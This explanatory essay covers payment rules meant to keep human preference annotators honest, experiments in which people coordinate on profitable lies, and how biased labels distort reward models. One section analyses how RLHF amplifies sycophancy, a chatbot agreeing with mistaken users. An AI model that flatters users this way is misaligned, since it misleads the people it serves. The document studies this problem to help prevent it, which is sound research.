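Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, spares the buyer from having to know those beliefs. Besides answering, each person predicts what share of people will give each answer, and a proper scoring rule rewards her for the prediction. Her answer itself scores well if it turns out to be surprisingly common:

score for an answer = ln (the share who gave it / the average predicted share)

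Suppose people predict, on average, that 18% will choose the shorter answer and 82% the longer one, but 25% choose the shorter and 75% the longer. Those who chose the shorter answer score 0.33, and those who chose the longer one score −0.09. The actual rule uses a geometric average of the predictions, but the principle is the same.

People have a reason to be honest because their own preferences affect their predictions of what others prefer. In the example with the longer and shorter answers, someone who prefers the shorter one thinks 35% of others will too, while someone who prefers the longer one thinks only about 16% of others will prefer the shorter one. Each side therefore expects its own answer to be more common than the crowd predicts.

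The Bayesian truth serum still assumes that people start with the same beliefs, although the buyer doesn't need to know them. It also doubles the number of questions, and its proof assumes that an unlimited number of people answer each one. This suits opinion polls much better than preference datasets, where paying hundreds of people to compare the same two answers would usually waste money. Other researchers have adapted the rule to small groups. However, Dasgupta and Ghosh point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) that in one such version, people earn the highest possible reward by all giving the same answer every time.

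### Subtracting the agreement that comes from habit

Dasgupta and Ghosh ask annotators only for their own labels. Their rule uses the fact that each annotator labels many items:

pay = (1 if she agrees with a peer on a shared item, otherwise 0) − (how often their labels on different items match)

In the simplest version, the buyer picks one item that the annotator labelled and her peer didn't, and another that the peer labelled and she didn't. If the two labels match, the buyer subtracts 1.

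If everyone calls every item good, annotators match as often on unrelated items as on shared ones, so nobody earns anything. Tossing a coin also earns nothing on average. If half the items are good and careful annotators judge each item correctly 80% of the time, two of them agree on a shared item 68% of the time and match on unrelated items 50% of the time. Each earns the difference, 0.18, on average. If 80% of the items are good, this falls to about 0.12, because labels on unrelated items match more often.

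Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone works carefully and reports honestly. They also show that adding a few trusted raters who always make an effort eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody does. The buyer doesn't have to identify these raters or pay annotators extra for agreeing with them. An annotator who guesses expects to earn nothing whoever her peer is, so even a small chance of being paired with a trusted rater gives her a reason to work, if the payments are large enough to cover her effort.

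The proofs assume that each item has a right answer, which a careful annotator finds more than half the time. Their guarantees don't cover an annotator whose tastes are opposite to those of her peers, who would earn more by reversing her labels than by reporting them honestly. To show that honesty pays best, Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that annotators can't tell items apart before working on them. That may be reasonable when students grade anonymous answers to the same exam question, but it is harder to accept for chatbot answers, where an annotator can see at a glance which one is longer.

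### When the bonus has a threshold

These guarantees are about average pay, so they hold only if an annotator's earnings rise in proportion to her score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that a bonus for passing a threshold can break them.

In the peer truth serum example, an annotator gets the top payment of $5 only when she and her peer both choose the shorter answer. This happens on 7% of pairs if she is honest and on 20% if she always clicks the shorter answer. Always clicking the shorter answer lowers her average pay from $1.19 to $1.00 a pair, but it makes her more likely to win a bonus that depends on how many top payments she collects.

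Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules under which an honest annotator is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty is then the best choice whatever threshold the buyer sets. A lottery in which each annotator's score sets her chance of winning a fixed prize can meet this condition, but it makes pay depend heavily on luck. If the score is the share of 100 questions on which she agrees with a peer, the lottery makes her pay one-tenth as sensitive to effort, relative to the pay's random variation.

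In their alternative, *enforced agreement*, the buyer decides in advance how often each answer should appear, for example 50 times each in 100 comparisons. If an annotator chose the longer answer 70 times, the buyer switches 20 of those labels at random before counting how often she matches a peer. She therefore gains nothing by reporting the popular answer too often. With two possible answers, the guarantee holds under the same condition as the peer truth serum's. It fails with more than two, so a buyer who also lets annotators declare a tie can't rely on it.

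In simulations with 50 annotators who each labelled 50 items, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus cost less than the other rules for a given level of effort. The simulated annotators could only choose how hard to work, so the results don't show how people would respond to having some of their labels switched.

### A rule for comparisons

If people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. Most of these rules ignore this relation between comparisons, but *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) builds a payment rule on it.

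Suppose annotator i compares answers a and a′. Write s_i = 1 if she chooses a and s_i = −1 if she chooses a′. The buyer finds a third answer, a″, and two peers who have compared it with the first two:

- Peer j compared a″ with a′, and s_j = 1 if j chose a″.
- Peer k compared a″ with a, and s_k = 1 if k chose a″.

The buyer then pays annotator i:

s_i s_j − s_i s_k

The annotator gains a point if her answer has the same sign as j's and loses one if it has the same sign as k's. In the pasta example, let A be the short correct answer, B the long one with the mistake about salt, and C a third answer. The annotator compares A with B, j compares C with B, and k compares C with A.

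| What the peers chose | Her pay if she chose A | Her pay if she chose B |
|---|---|---|
| C over B, and A over C | 2 | −2 |
| C over B, and C over A | 0 | 0 |
| B over C, and A over C | 0 | 0 |
| B over C, and C over A | −2 | 2 |

An annotator who prefers A to B gains two points when her peers' choices put A over C and C over B. She loses two when they put B over C and C over A, because the three choices then form a cycle. The buyer can add two points to every payment so that nobody owes money.

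If the annotator prefers A, she has some reason to think A is a good answer and B a poor one. She should therefore consider the first row of the table more likely than the last, which makes choosing A the better bet. The buyer doesn't need to know the probabilities, and the annotator doesn't need to calculate them.

The argument depends on *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a random annotator is more likely than not to prefer A to B, and B to C, then the probability that she prefers A to C must be higher than either of those two probabilities. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, more than 70% must prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry formula meets this condition and gives 78%. Chen and colleagues also assume that an annotator has no reason to expect either answer to win before reading them, and that annotators' tastes are similar enough that it doesn't matter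 which peers the buyer picks.

Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and anyone who lies while the others are honest earns less on average. No equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more than honesty, and the only other one that pays as much is the one in which all the annotators reverse their labels. If everyone gives a fixed or random answer, they earn zero on average. The theorem doesn't rule out better-paying equilibria in which people follow different strategies, but Chen and colleagues think these would take too much coordination to arise naturally.

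Each annotator has to make only one comparison, but the buyer needs at least three answers to each prompt and enough comparisons to link them. Adding the missing comparisons can make a dataset up to six times larger.

Chen and colleagues also calculated what 249 people would have earned from their existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Over 75% would have had positive pay, compared with about half if their choices had been random. The researchers had picked a group likely to have similar tastes, women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same parts of Japan and had spent over five minutes on the task. The test shows that such a group's tastes can be regular enough for the formula to reward them. Since nobody was choosing answers for money, it can't show whether the payments would keep people honest.

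Chen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that annotators have similar tastes when they judge the quality of chatbot answers, but not when they judge polarised topics such as politics. If annotators split into two camps over how much a chatbot should hedge, someone whose two peers are both in the other camp may earn more by lying.

### If everyone chooses the longer answer

The formula does not include answer quality. Suppose every annotator chooses the longer answer. Their choices can never form a cycle, because answers can be ranked by length. Each annotator earns two points when the third answer's length falls between the other two, which happens a third of the time, and nothing otherwise, so her average pay is 2/3 of a point.

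Now suppose that they all read the answers and report honestly, and that each label has an 80% chance of favouring the better answer. This is a simplification, since people make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better. Without mistakes, their average pay would also be 2/3. Mistakes at this rate shrink the link between any two labels to (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36 of its full strength, so average pay falls to 0.24. The annotators who don't read the answers earn 2/3, almost three times as much.

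This doesn't contradict the theorem. In Chen and colleagues' model, an annotator learns only which answer in a pair she prefers, and a strategy is a way of turning that preference into a label. Choosing by length uses other information, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

An annotator would also gain nothing by being the only one to read the answers while her peers choose by length. If length is unrelated to quality, her honest labels are unrelated to theirs and earn her zero on average. With the same 80% accuracy for honest annotators, choosing by length pays better than reading once about 26% of the other annotators do it, even without counting the time it saves. If longer answers also tend to be better, choosing by length earns something from honest peers too, so it pays better at an even smaller share.

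*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that other peer-prediction rules have the same weakness. The proof covers any rule that pays people based only on their reports and doesn't require the buyer to know in advance how opinions are distributed. The paper's main example is students who grade each other's essays. All the graders can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes almost without reading it.

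Suppose annotators' opinions about quality agree with each other exactly as often, and in the same pattern, as their impressions of some superficial feature. The buyer can't tell from the labels which of the two the annotators are reporting, so any payment formula based on the labels must pay the same for both. But forming an opinion about quality takes effort, so all the annotators are better off reporting the superficial feature. Every such formula has a case where this happens, although a particular project may not be one.

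Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, annotators can earn more by all clicking the longer answer than by answering honestly. If the buyer shuffles the positions of the answers, annotators who all click the longer one always agree on a shared pair and match on unrelated pairs half the time. Each earns the difference, 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honest annotators who are right 80% of the time. Trusted raters who are also right 80% of the time would have to make up about 74% of an annotator's possible peers before honesty paid her better.

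Miller and colleagues had noticed a related problem with Prendergast's yes-men. An employee who has her own view and some idea of what the boss thinks will use both to predict the boss's report. They concluded that no scoring formula could recover her own view from her report alone. They recommended asking about several qualities separately, so that nothing a rater notices beyond those qualities would help her predict the next rater's answers.

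A buyer who suspects that annotators choose answers by length can also measure length and adjust the payments. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the buyer could put the longer answer on the same side in the shared pair and in the two unrelated pairs. Annotators who always choose the longer answer would then match every time on both the shared and the unrelated pairs, so they would earn nothing. But the buyer has to anticipate each shortcut. This is especially hard when annotators rely on the same chatbot, because the buyer may not know which one they use.

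### Checking a few labels instead

Gao and colleagues recommend dropping payments for agreement with peers. Instead, the buyer checks a random share of labels against the judgement of someone trustworthy, pays the annotator according to how well those labels match, and pays a fixed amount for each unchecked label.

Suppose reading carefully takes extra effort that an annotator values at 10 cents per pair, compared with judging by length. If a careful label earns her 50 cents more on average than a length-based one when the buyer checks it, the buyer must check at least 20% of labels to make careful reading worthwhile. Her pay doesn't depend on what other annotators do, so she has no reason to guess or copy their answers.

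Now suppose the buyer pays for agreement with peers on the unchecked labels, and all of the annotator's peers judge by length. If a careful label then earns 30 cents less than the shortcut when unchecked, the buyer has to check half of all labels to make careful work worthwhile. At that rate, being careful gains the annotator an average of 25 cents per label from the checks and loses her an average of 15 cents from the unchecked labels. The difference just covers her 10 cents of effort. The payments for agreement have more than doubled the number of checks the buyer needs.

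Gao and colleagues prove that adding a peer-prediction rule to random checks never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best-paying equilibrium. The proof covers all the rules they knew of that need no advance knowledge of opinions. It assumes that annotators can all see some shared feature without effort, and that the buyer scores the checks in a particular way. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful on a large project. Both could be right, because even if peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, that number may be more than a buyer can afford.

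The remedy also works better for essays than for preference data. A teaching assistant can give a mark that is roughly right on average, and grades cost the university nothing to hand out. But a buyer of preference data has to pay annotators money and rely on an expert's taste, which annotators can learn to copy.

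## Experiments on payments for truthful answers

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled experiment on how people respond to peer prediction. It recruited 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk for 861 games. Hardly any of the groups paid by peer prediction ended up answering honestly. Other experiments have found more favorable results for these payment rules, but many of them tested something slightly different.

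### The candy game

The game uses a Halloween story. A group of children visit a house that is equally likely to be either of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks the children which candy they got and pays each child based on all of their answers. The candy represents an annotator's private opinion, and the clown represents a buyer who can't check that opinion.

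In the first version, the same three people played 20 rounds together. A player's reward depended on her own report and that of one other player, chosen at random:

| Her report | Reward if the other player reports M&M's | Reward if the other player reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

At the end, each player received $1 plus her average reward. Players had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting, so few of them can have badly misunderstood the game.

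A player earns more on average by answering honestly if the others do too. A player with gummy bears expects about 90 cents for reporting them and 57 cents for claiming M&M's, because her own candy suggests that the house gives out mostly gummy bears. Three honest players would average 91 cents each, but they would get $1.50 each if they all always said M&M's.

The players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier reports, which was enough for many groups to coordinate. The share of games in which everyone reported M&M's regardless of what they had received rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of games ended with everyone reporting honestly.

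### Making the lie less profitable

Gao and colleagues then changed the payments to make this kind of agreement harder or less attractive. In a second version, any match paid $1.50 and any mismatch paid 10 cents, so neither candy was the obvious one to agree on. Players often settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy.

Two other versions had four players, and each player's reward depended on the other three players' reports. In one version, a player could earn 10 cents more by reporting a different candy whenever the other three all reported the same one. In the other, players earned almost nothing if all four reported the same candy.

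| Version | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all report the same candy | Games that settled on a fixed pattern | Games that ended honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% (all M&M's) | About 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% (three against one) | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% (all M&M's) | None |

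The last two versions stopped groups from agreeing on one candy, but they didn't make most players honest. More than half of the players in version 3 reported almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the complicated payment table rewarded. By the end of version 4, about a quarter of players always reported M&M's, although they would earn 15 cents each if their whole group did this. Only 20% of players in version 3 and 16% in version 4 were honest throughout.

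The researchers also had people play alone for a fixed 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of them told the truth for the whole game, although they had nothing to gain by it. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice, and that peer prediction gave the other players a reason to look for a better one. They conclude that peer prediction payments may do harm when telling the truth takes no more effort than scheming. However, the people on fixed pay also never saw anyone else's reports, so the payment wasn't the only difference between the groups.

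### Would annotators do the same?

The game made lying unusually easy. The instructions stressed that players could claim either candy, because workers on Mechanical Turk tend to associate misreporting with having their work rejected. Each player also kept the same partners and saw their previous reports, whereas annotators rarely see their peers' labels.

Getting the private information took no effort either, since a player only had to look at her candy. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, Lehmann (2024) argues that this heavily favours fixed pay. An annotator on fixed pay has to read two long answers before she has anything to report, and may decide not to read them.

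In other ways annotators are better placed than the players were. They may label thousands of pairs, which gives them much longer to learn what pays, and they can compare notes on forums. The experiment shows that ordinary people can find a profitable lie within 20 rounds without communicating, if they can see what others report. It doesn't show how often annotators would collude.

### Tests in which people knew the rule

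In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) tested several payment schemes on workers who had a reason to give a lazy answer. Workers counted the phones, cameras and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd, which contained 34. Some workers first read that such images contained 60 on average, which gave them a plausible number to report without counting carefully. Each combination of payment scheme and hint covered 100 tasks on Mechanical Turk.

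| Payment | Error in the average count after the false hint |
|---|---|
| 5 cents, no bonus | 5.6 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 cents for agreeing with another worker | 3.3 |
| 1 cent, plus a peer truth serum bonus | 0.8 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 11.7 |

The experiment used a simplified version of the peer truth serum. A worker who matched another worker earned an extra 1 cent if their count was close to the average they had read about, and 6 cents otherwise. This clearly did better than no bonus. Its advantage over a plain bonus for agreement was less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

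There are other reasons for caution. Faltings and colleagues also paid some workers 1 cent with no bonus. After the false hint, these workers' error was only 2.8, half that of the workers who got 5 cents. Lower pay is unlikely to make people count better, so gaps of two or three devices may be mostly noise. The bonus may also have acted as a hint. If matching near 60 pays 1 cent and matching elsewhere pays 6, a worker could reasonably guess that 60 is wrong.

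The Bayesian truth serum made the counts less accurate even without a hint, apparently because it confused people. Of those paid this way, 28.5% found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other payments.

Radanovic (2016) tried a later version of the peer truth serum on students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, who earned bonus points towards their own grades by grading each other's quizzes. Students took a tutorial on how the points worked and were tested on it. Graders made errors on 6.9% of items under the peer truth serum, 10.5% when they earned points for agreement and 12.0% when they earned a fixed number of points. Only 14 to 16 students graded under each scheme, but the peer truth serum's advantage over both other schemes was larger than chance would usually produce. Kamble (2015), in *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks*, also found more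 truthful behaviour on Mechanical Turk under new payments than under the best existing ones.

Like most experiments on pay, these used tasks with correct answers that people had little reason to hide, so the results mainly show that the payments make people answer carefully.

### Betting on other people's answers

In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) designed a payment rule that can be explained in a couple of sentences. Participants first see what share of people are expected to answer yes. Those who then answer yes earn the actual share minus the expected share, and those who answer no earn the expected share minus the actual share. If the expected share is 44% and 54% say yes, everyone who answered yes earns 10 pence and everyone who answered no loses 10 pence.

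In the first experiment, 210 students on Prolific guessed which of two boxes of coloured balls the computer had chosen. They could draw a ball as a clue, but only after counting the zeros in a grid of digits. Peer betting made them 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting than a flat fee did. Paying for correct guesses, which requires an answer key, made them 23 points more likely, so peer betting had well over half the effect. Under all three payments, students who drew a ball typically guessed the box its colour suggested. Peer betting therefore increased effort, but there was little dishonesty for it to correct.

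The second experiment asked about behaviour that people might want to hide. In autumn 2020, several hundred students in the UK said whether they had recently done things that Covid guidance advised against, such as standing less than two metres from the next person in a queue. With peer betting, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit to a given lapse in the first week and 8 to 9 points more likely in the second. Another group saw the previous week's percentages but received a flat fee, and this made no clear difference to their answers, so the bet itself seems to have mattered.

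This test comes closer to strategic labelling than the others, because participants knew how the payment worked and had a mild reason to misreport. But peer betting had no effect when the statements said "at least twice" instead of "at least once". Baillon and colleagues suggest that a repeated lapse is harder to blame on other people and so more embarrassing to admit. If they are right, the payment did not work when people had a stronger reason to lie.

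Nobody could check whether the extra admissions were true. In the first week, the expected shares came from an earlier survey that paid a flat fee. A participant who expected the bet to draw out more admissions than that survey had could have expected to profit from saying yes, whether or not it was true.

As with the peer truth serum, a buyer of preference data would need to know how often shorter answers win. Suppose the bet is worth up to a dollar, and an annotator prefers the shorter answer and thinks 35% of her peers do too. If the buyer correctly announces that shorter answers win 20% of the time, the annotator expects to gain 15 cents by reporting her true preference. If the buyer has no estimate and uses 50%, the annotator expects to gain 15 cents by lying.

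### Tests in which people heard only that honesty pays

Few people could follow the formula behind the Bayesian truth serum, so researchers usually just tell participants that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". It would work equally well if researchers never calculated a score, as long as participants believed the claim.

Gao and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment designed to evaluate the incentives of such a rule. In this 2012 survey, more than 2,000 American psychologists anonymously answered questions about ten dubious research practices. The researchers told some respondents that they would donate more to a charity the respondent chose if the answers were more truthful, as measured by an algorithm published in *Science*. The donations did depend on this algorithm, the Bayesian truth serum, but the survey didn't explain its formula.

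Among psychologists who read this message, 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the others. They were also more likely to admit presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it (35% compared with 27%). Most of the other differences were small. People seem to have little reason to confess falsely to these things, so the message probably did make some of them more honest. But the survey can't show whether the formula had any effect beyond the belief that somebody was measuring honesty.

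For *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked 3,854 workers on Mechanical Turk to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. About half of the workers were also told that an algorithm would score how truthful they were, and that the top third would earn an extra 50 cents. These workers reported tails 47% of the time, compared with 43% for the rest. Honest reports would average 50%. If nobody reported a head as a tail, workers misreported about 14% of their tails as heads without the message and 6% with it.

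In a similar experiment with dice, some workers could also see the score that each answer would earn. The totals they reported over five rolls were somewhat closer to honest ones. But the difference between the individual rolls they reported and those of workers who had only read the message was small enough to be chance. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that where workers saw no scores, the message alone may explain the improvement, and that "the threat of an angry god" might work just as well.

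Lehmann objects that coins and dice are a poor test of any such rule. The Bayesian truth serum assumes that people treat their own answer as evidence about other people's answers, but someone whose coin lands on tails learns nothing about anyone else's coin.

Ray Weaver and Prelec ran a more informative series of experiments, which Lehmann describes. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, so the researchers could catch false claims. In some versions, participants earned money for every name they claimed to know, which made them claim more of the invented ones. Telling them that honesty would maximise their pay almost entirely removed this effect.

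One version left out that message and showed people their scores after each question, and they claimed fewer invented names as they went on. Lehmann considers this weak evidence that people can learn to be honest from the rule itself. There is very little other evidence of this kind.

The message doesn't always work so well. In a study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, 40% of students voted to donate to a public good when the vote was real, but 81% said they would when it was hypothetical. Telling them that honesty would pay lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. Warning students that people tend to overstate their generosity worked as well. Lehmann also attributes the truth serum's success in Shaw and colleagues' content-analysis experiment to the message, since the workers didn't know how the formula worked.

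A vendor could easily put such a message at the top of its guidelines, and these studies suggest it might help a little at first. But the promise holds only if other annotators are honest too and the rule's other assumptions are true. Lehmann mentions a study in which honest participants did not earn the most. People who take a single survey will never find this out, but annotators who do the same work for months and compare their earnings might, and they would then have less reason to believe the vendor's other instructions.

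### How strong the evidence is

Lehmann's review finds limited and generally weak evidence that these rules make people more truthful, and Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Lehmann attributes much of this to the rules' complexity. The rules with the best theoretical guarantees tend to be the hardest to explain, so researchers either confuse their participants or test a reassuring message instead of the rule itself.

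In 2022, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a rule for paying people for forecasts under which honesty was, in theory, the best strategy. They found that giving people information about the rule made their reports less truthful. Peer prediction also requires each person to trust that the others will be honest.

The experiments described here also rarely tested the conditions under which preference data would be collected. When researchers explained the payment, the task usually had a correct answer that people had little reason to hide, and researchers mostly withheld the formula from people who had a reason to lie. The Covid survey did explain its payment rule to people who had a reason to lie, and its results were mixed.

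None of these experiments asked people to compare chatbot answers. A closer test would give annotators a reviewer who is known to favour long answers, offer and explain a peer-prediction bonus to half of them, and ask everyone after the final payment which answers they privately preferred. If the bonus works, the annotators who could earn it should have changed fewer of their answers to suit the reviewer. Including pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse would help detect whether annotators are all choosing by length.

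## What strategic labels do to a reward model

If payments and checks fail to keep annotators honest, the reward model learns from whatever labels they gave. The harm depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but more on whether the errors are biased in the same direction.

### Coin flips and a shared rule

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one. If all annotators report honestly, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the short answer 0.41 points ahead. This lead is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of 60/40.

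Now suppose annotators flip a coin for 30% of the labels. The short answer wins 60% of the other labels and half of the coin flips, or 57% overall. It still leads, but by only 0.28 points.

If annotators instead label the same 30% by choosing the longer answer, because they expect their reviewers to accept it, the short answer wins only 42% of comparisons (60% of the remaining 70%). The reward model then learns to score the short answer 0.32 points below the longer one, the opposite of what most annotators think.

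The number of wrong labels is similar in both cases. Out of 100 labels, the coin flips change 15 on average, nine from short to long and six from long to short, so they mostly cancel out. The rule changes 18, all of them from short to long.

Let p be the share of annotators who sincerely prefer the short answer, and s the share of labels that follow the rule. The two answers tie when:

(1 − s) × p = 1/2

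The tipping point is therefore:

s = 1 − 1/(2p)

When p is 60%, the ranking reverses once more than one sixth of the labels follow the rule. That threshold would be 44% if 90% of annotators preferred the short answer, but only 9% if 55% did. A shared rule therefore does the most damage on close questions, where annotators may also feel least dishonest about giving the safe answer. If annotators flipped coins instead of following the rule, the short answer would stay ahead until every label was a coin flip.

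### More labels and more agreement

With 100 labels that include the shared rule, the short answer has about a 5% chance of coming out ahead by luck, and with 1,000 it has almost none. More labels of the same kind just make the buyer more certain of the wrong ranking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a shared bias can remain after averaging even if the annotators don't influence each other.

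Agreement between annotators, the usual measure of label quality, can also rise as labels get worse. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the short answer in half of a dataset's pairs, and 60% prefer the long answer in the other half. Two honest annotators would agree 52% of the time. If 30% of labels are coin flips, agreement falls to 51%, but if 30% follow the rule, it rises to 55%. If 60% follow the rule, it reaches 68%. A buyer who chose the vendor with the highest agreement would pick the one whose annotators most often followed the rule instead of their own preferences.

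Annotators may also agree often because the questions are easy or because they all follow detailed guidelines. Buyers also select annotators for agreement. Coyne notes that for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Unexpectedly high agreement on questions of taste is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that anyone misreported.

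### How training enlarges the error

A company trains its chatbot to score well with the reward model, and this can turn a small error into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step with a standard formula for the ideal result of training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving the short and the long answer equally often.

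| Labels | Short answer's lead | Long answers after training, β = 1 | Long answers after training, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 0.41 | 40% | 2% |
| 30% coin flips | 0.28 | 43% | 6% |
| 30% "choose the longer" | −0.32 | 58% | 96% |

With hard training, the coin flips make almost no difference, because the chatbot still gives the short answer nearly every time. Under the shared rule, a 58% majority for the long answer is enough for the same training to make the chatbot give that answer nearly every time.

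Shapira and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry formula to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users who are mistaken. They prove that, under this formula, the reward model scores agreement higher on average whenever the average log-odds favour it, even with unlimited data. Averaging log-odds gives heavy weight to one-sided comparisons. Suppose annotators compare one answer that corrects a user's mistake with ten that agree with the user. Nine of the ten each beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, a blatant falsehood, beats it 2% of the time. The tenth answer's log-odds outweigh those of the other nine combined, so the reward model scores the correction slightly higher on average.

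If some annotators then start approving the falsehood because their reviewer likes agreeable answers, raising its share to 20%, the average swings to 0.23 points in favour of agreement. The majority verdict doesn't change in any of the ten comparisons, so a buyer who looked only at majorities would miss the swing.

### Experiments with damaged labels

Researchers usually study bad labels by making a known share of a dataset's labels wrong and training on the result. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. They had a language model write pairs of answers, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth about which answer was better. They then labelled the pairs with 5% to 50% of the labels wrong, trained the language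 model on those labels with DPO, and measured how often its new answers beat its old ones.

Adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points when under 30% of labels were wrong, and by 20 to 30 points when over 40% were. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, which may explain why companies get useful results from very noisy data.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error and concluded that the rate of errors matters more than their type. The first kind reversed labels at random, the second made mistakes more likely on close pairs, and the third added separate random noise to each answer's score. None of them favored a particular kind of answer, so the conclusion doesn't cover errors caused by a rule that many annotators share.

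More recent work has found that random errors are also hard to notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped labels in Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, which has about 160,000 training pairs, and trained a smaller and a larger reward model on the result. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped in the smaller model's training data and 33% in the larger model's. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranked as the original annotators had, hardly changed, falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped.

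Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half of all labels were wrong, picking the highest-scoring answer was no better than picking one at random, as measured by a reward model trained on the original labels. The scores from the model trained on the wrong labels still rose with every increase in the number of answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the results were steadily improving.

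In another part of Wu's experiment, the effect of reversing labels depended heavily on which pairs were chosen. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers' scores were furthest apart had little effect on the reward model, while reversing the 30% where they were closest nearly destroyed what it had learned. In the second case, the smaller model changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when Wu reversed the same number of labels at random. If annotators defer to reviewers mostly when they are unsure, strategic labels would also cluster on close pairs. But the comparison overstates the likely harm, because Wu reversed every label in the group, while an annotator who defers will often give the same label she would have given anyway.

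Other tests also use errors with no common direction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) includes "systematic shift noise", which, despite its name, moves an annotator's rating of how strongly she prefers an answer one step up or down with equal probability. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger. Its results got worse when the errors were uniform but held up when they fell mostly on near ties.

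*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates something closer to a shared rule. The true score of an answer is a weighted sum of 20 features, and an AI teacher labels pairs of answers using the true weights plus a push in one fixed direction. A stronger push makes more of the labels contradict the true scores. Collecting more labels from this teacher can't average the push out, because it never changes.

Human labels sometimes contain errors that random labeling can't explain. In two sets of human comparisons of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 55% and 60% of the labels contradicted the task's true reward. Random labels would contradict it about half the time. This could happen without any dishonesty if the people shared a mistaken idea of good performance, or if they were judging something the true reward leaves out, such as how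 natural the movement looked.

### Training methods that allow for noise

Several training methods try to undo the effect of wrong labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips with the same known probability ε, below one half. DPO normally adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model finds the recorded choice unlikely. They replace it with:

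[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

The random flips then cancel out on average. In a test on film reviews with 40% of 10,000 training labels reversed, the corrected method produced reviews with an average score of 0.99, as good as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88. The correction needs more labels as the noise grows, roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many when a fraction ε are flipped, or about six times as many at 30%.

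For a single pair with many labels, the correction amounts to replacing the share q that an answer won with:

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the coin-flip example, 15% of labels change, so ε is 0.15. The correction raises the short answer's share from 57% to 60%, which is the share of annotators who sincerely prefer it. But if a buyer applies the same correction to the labels that follow the shared rule, the short answer's share falls from 42% to 39%. The correction widens every lead, even when the wrong answer is ahead, so here it moves the reward model further from what annotators think.

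Some newer methods allow the error rate to vary between items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that this is more realistic because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. The paper estimates that under 4% of labels are noisy in HelpSteer, compared with 39% in Anthropic's dataset. Such figures help a developer choose ε, but they don't show in which direction the errors are biased. Wu notes that methods of this kind all assume developers can identify the pattern of corruption.

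Developers can also let a model decide which labels to trust. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, generally did not help, but filtering the data by confidence worked for some types of noise. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 20% to 25% of human labels that a model disagreed with in two datasets. Training on the reversed labels gave better results than training on the originals.

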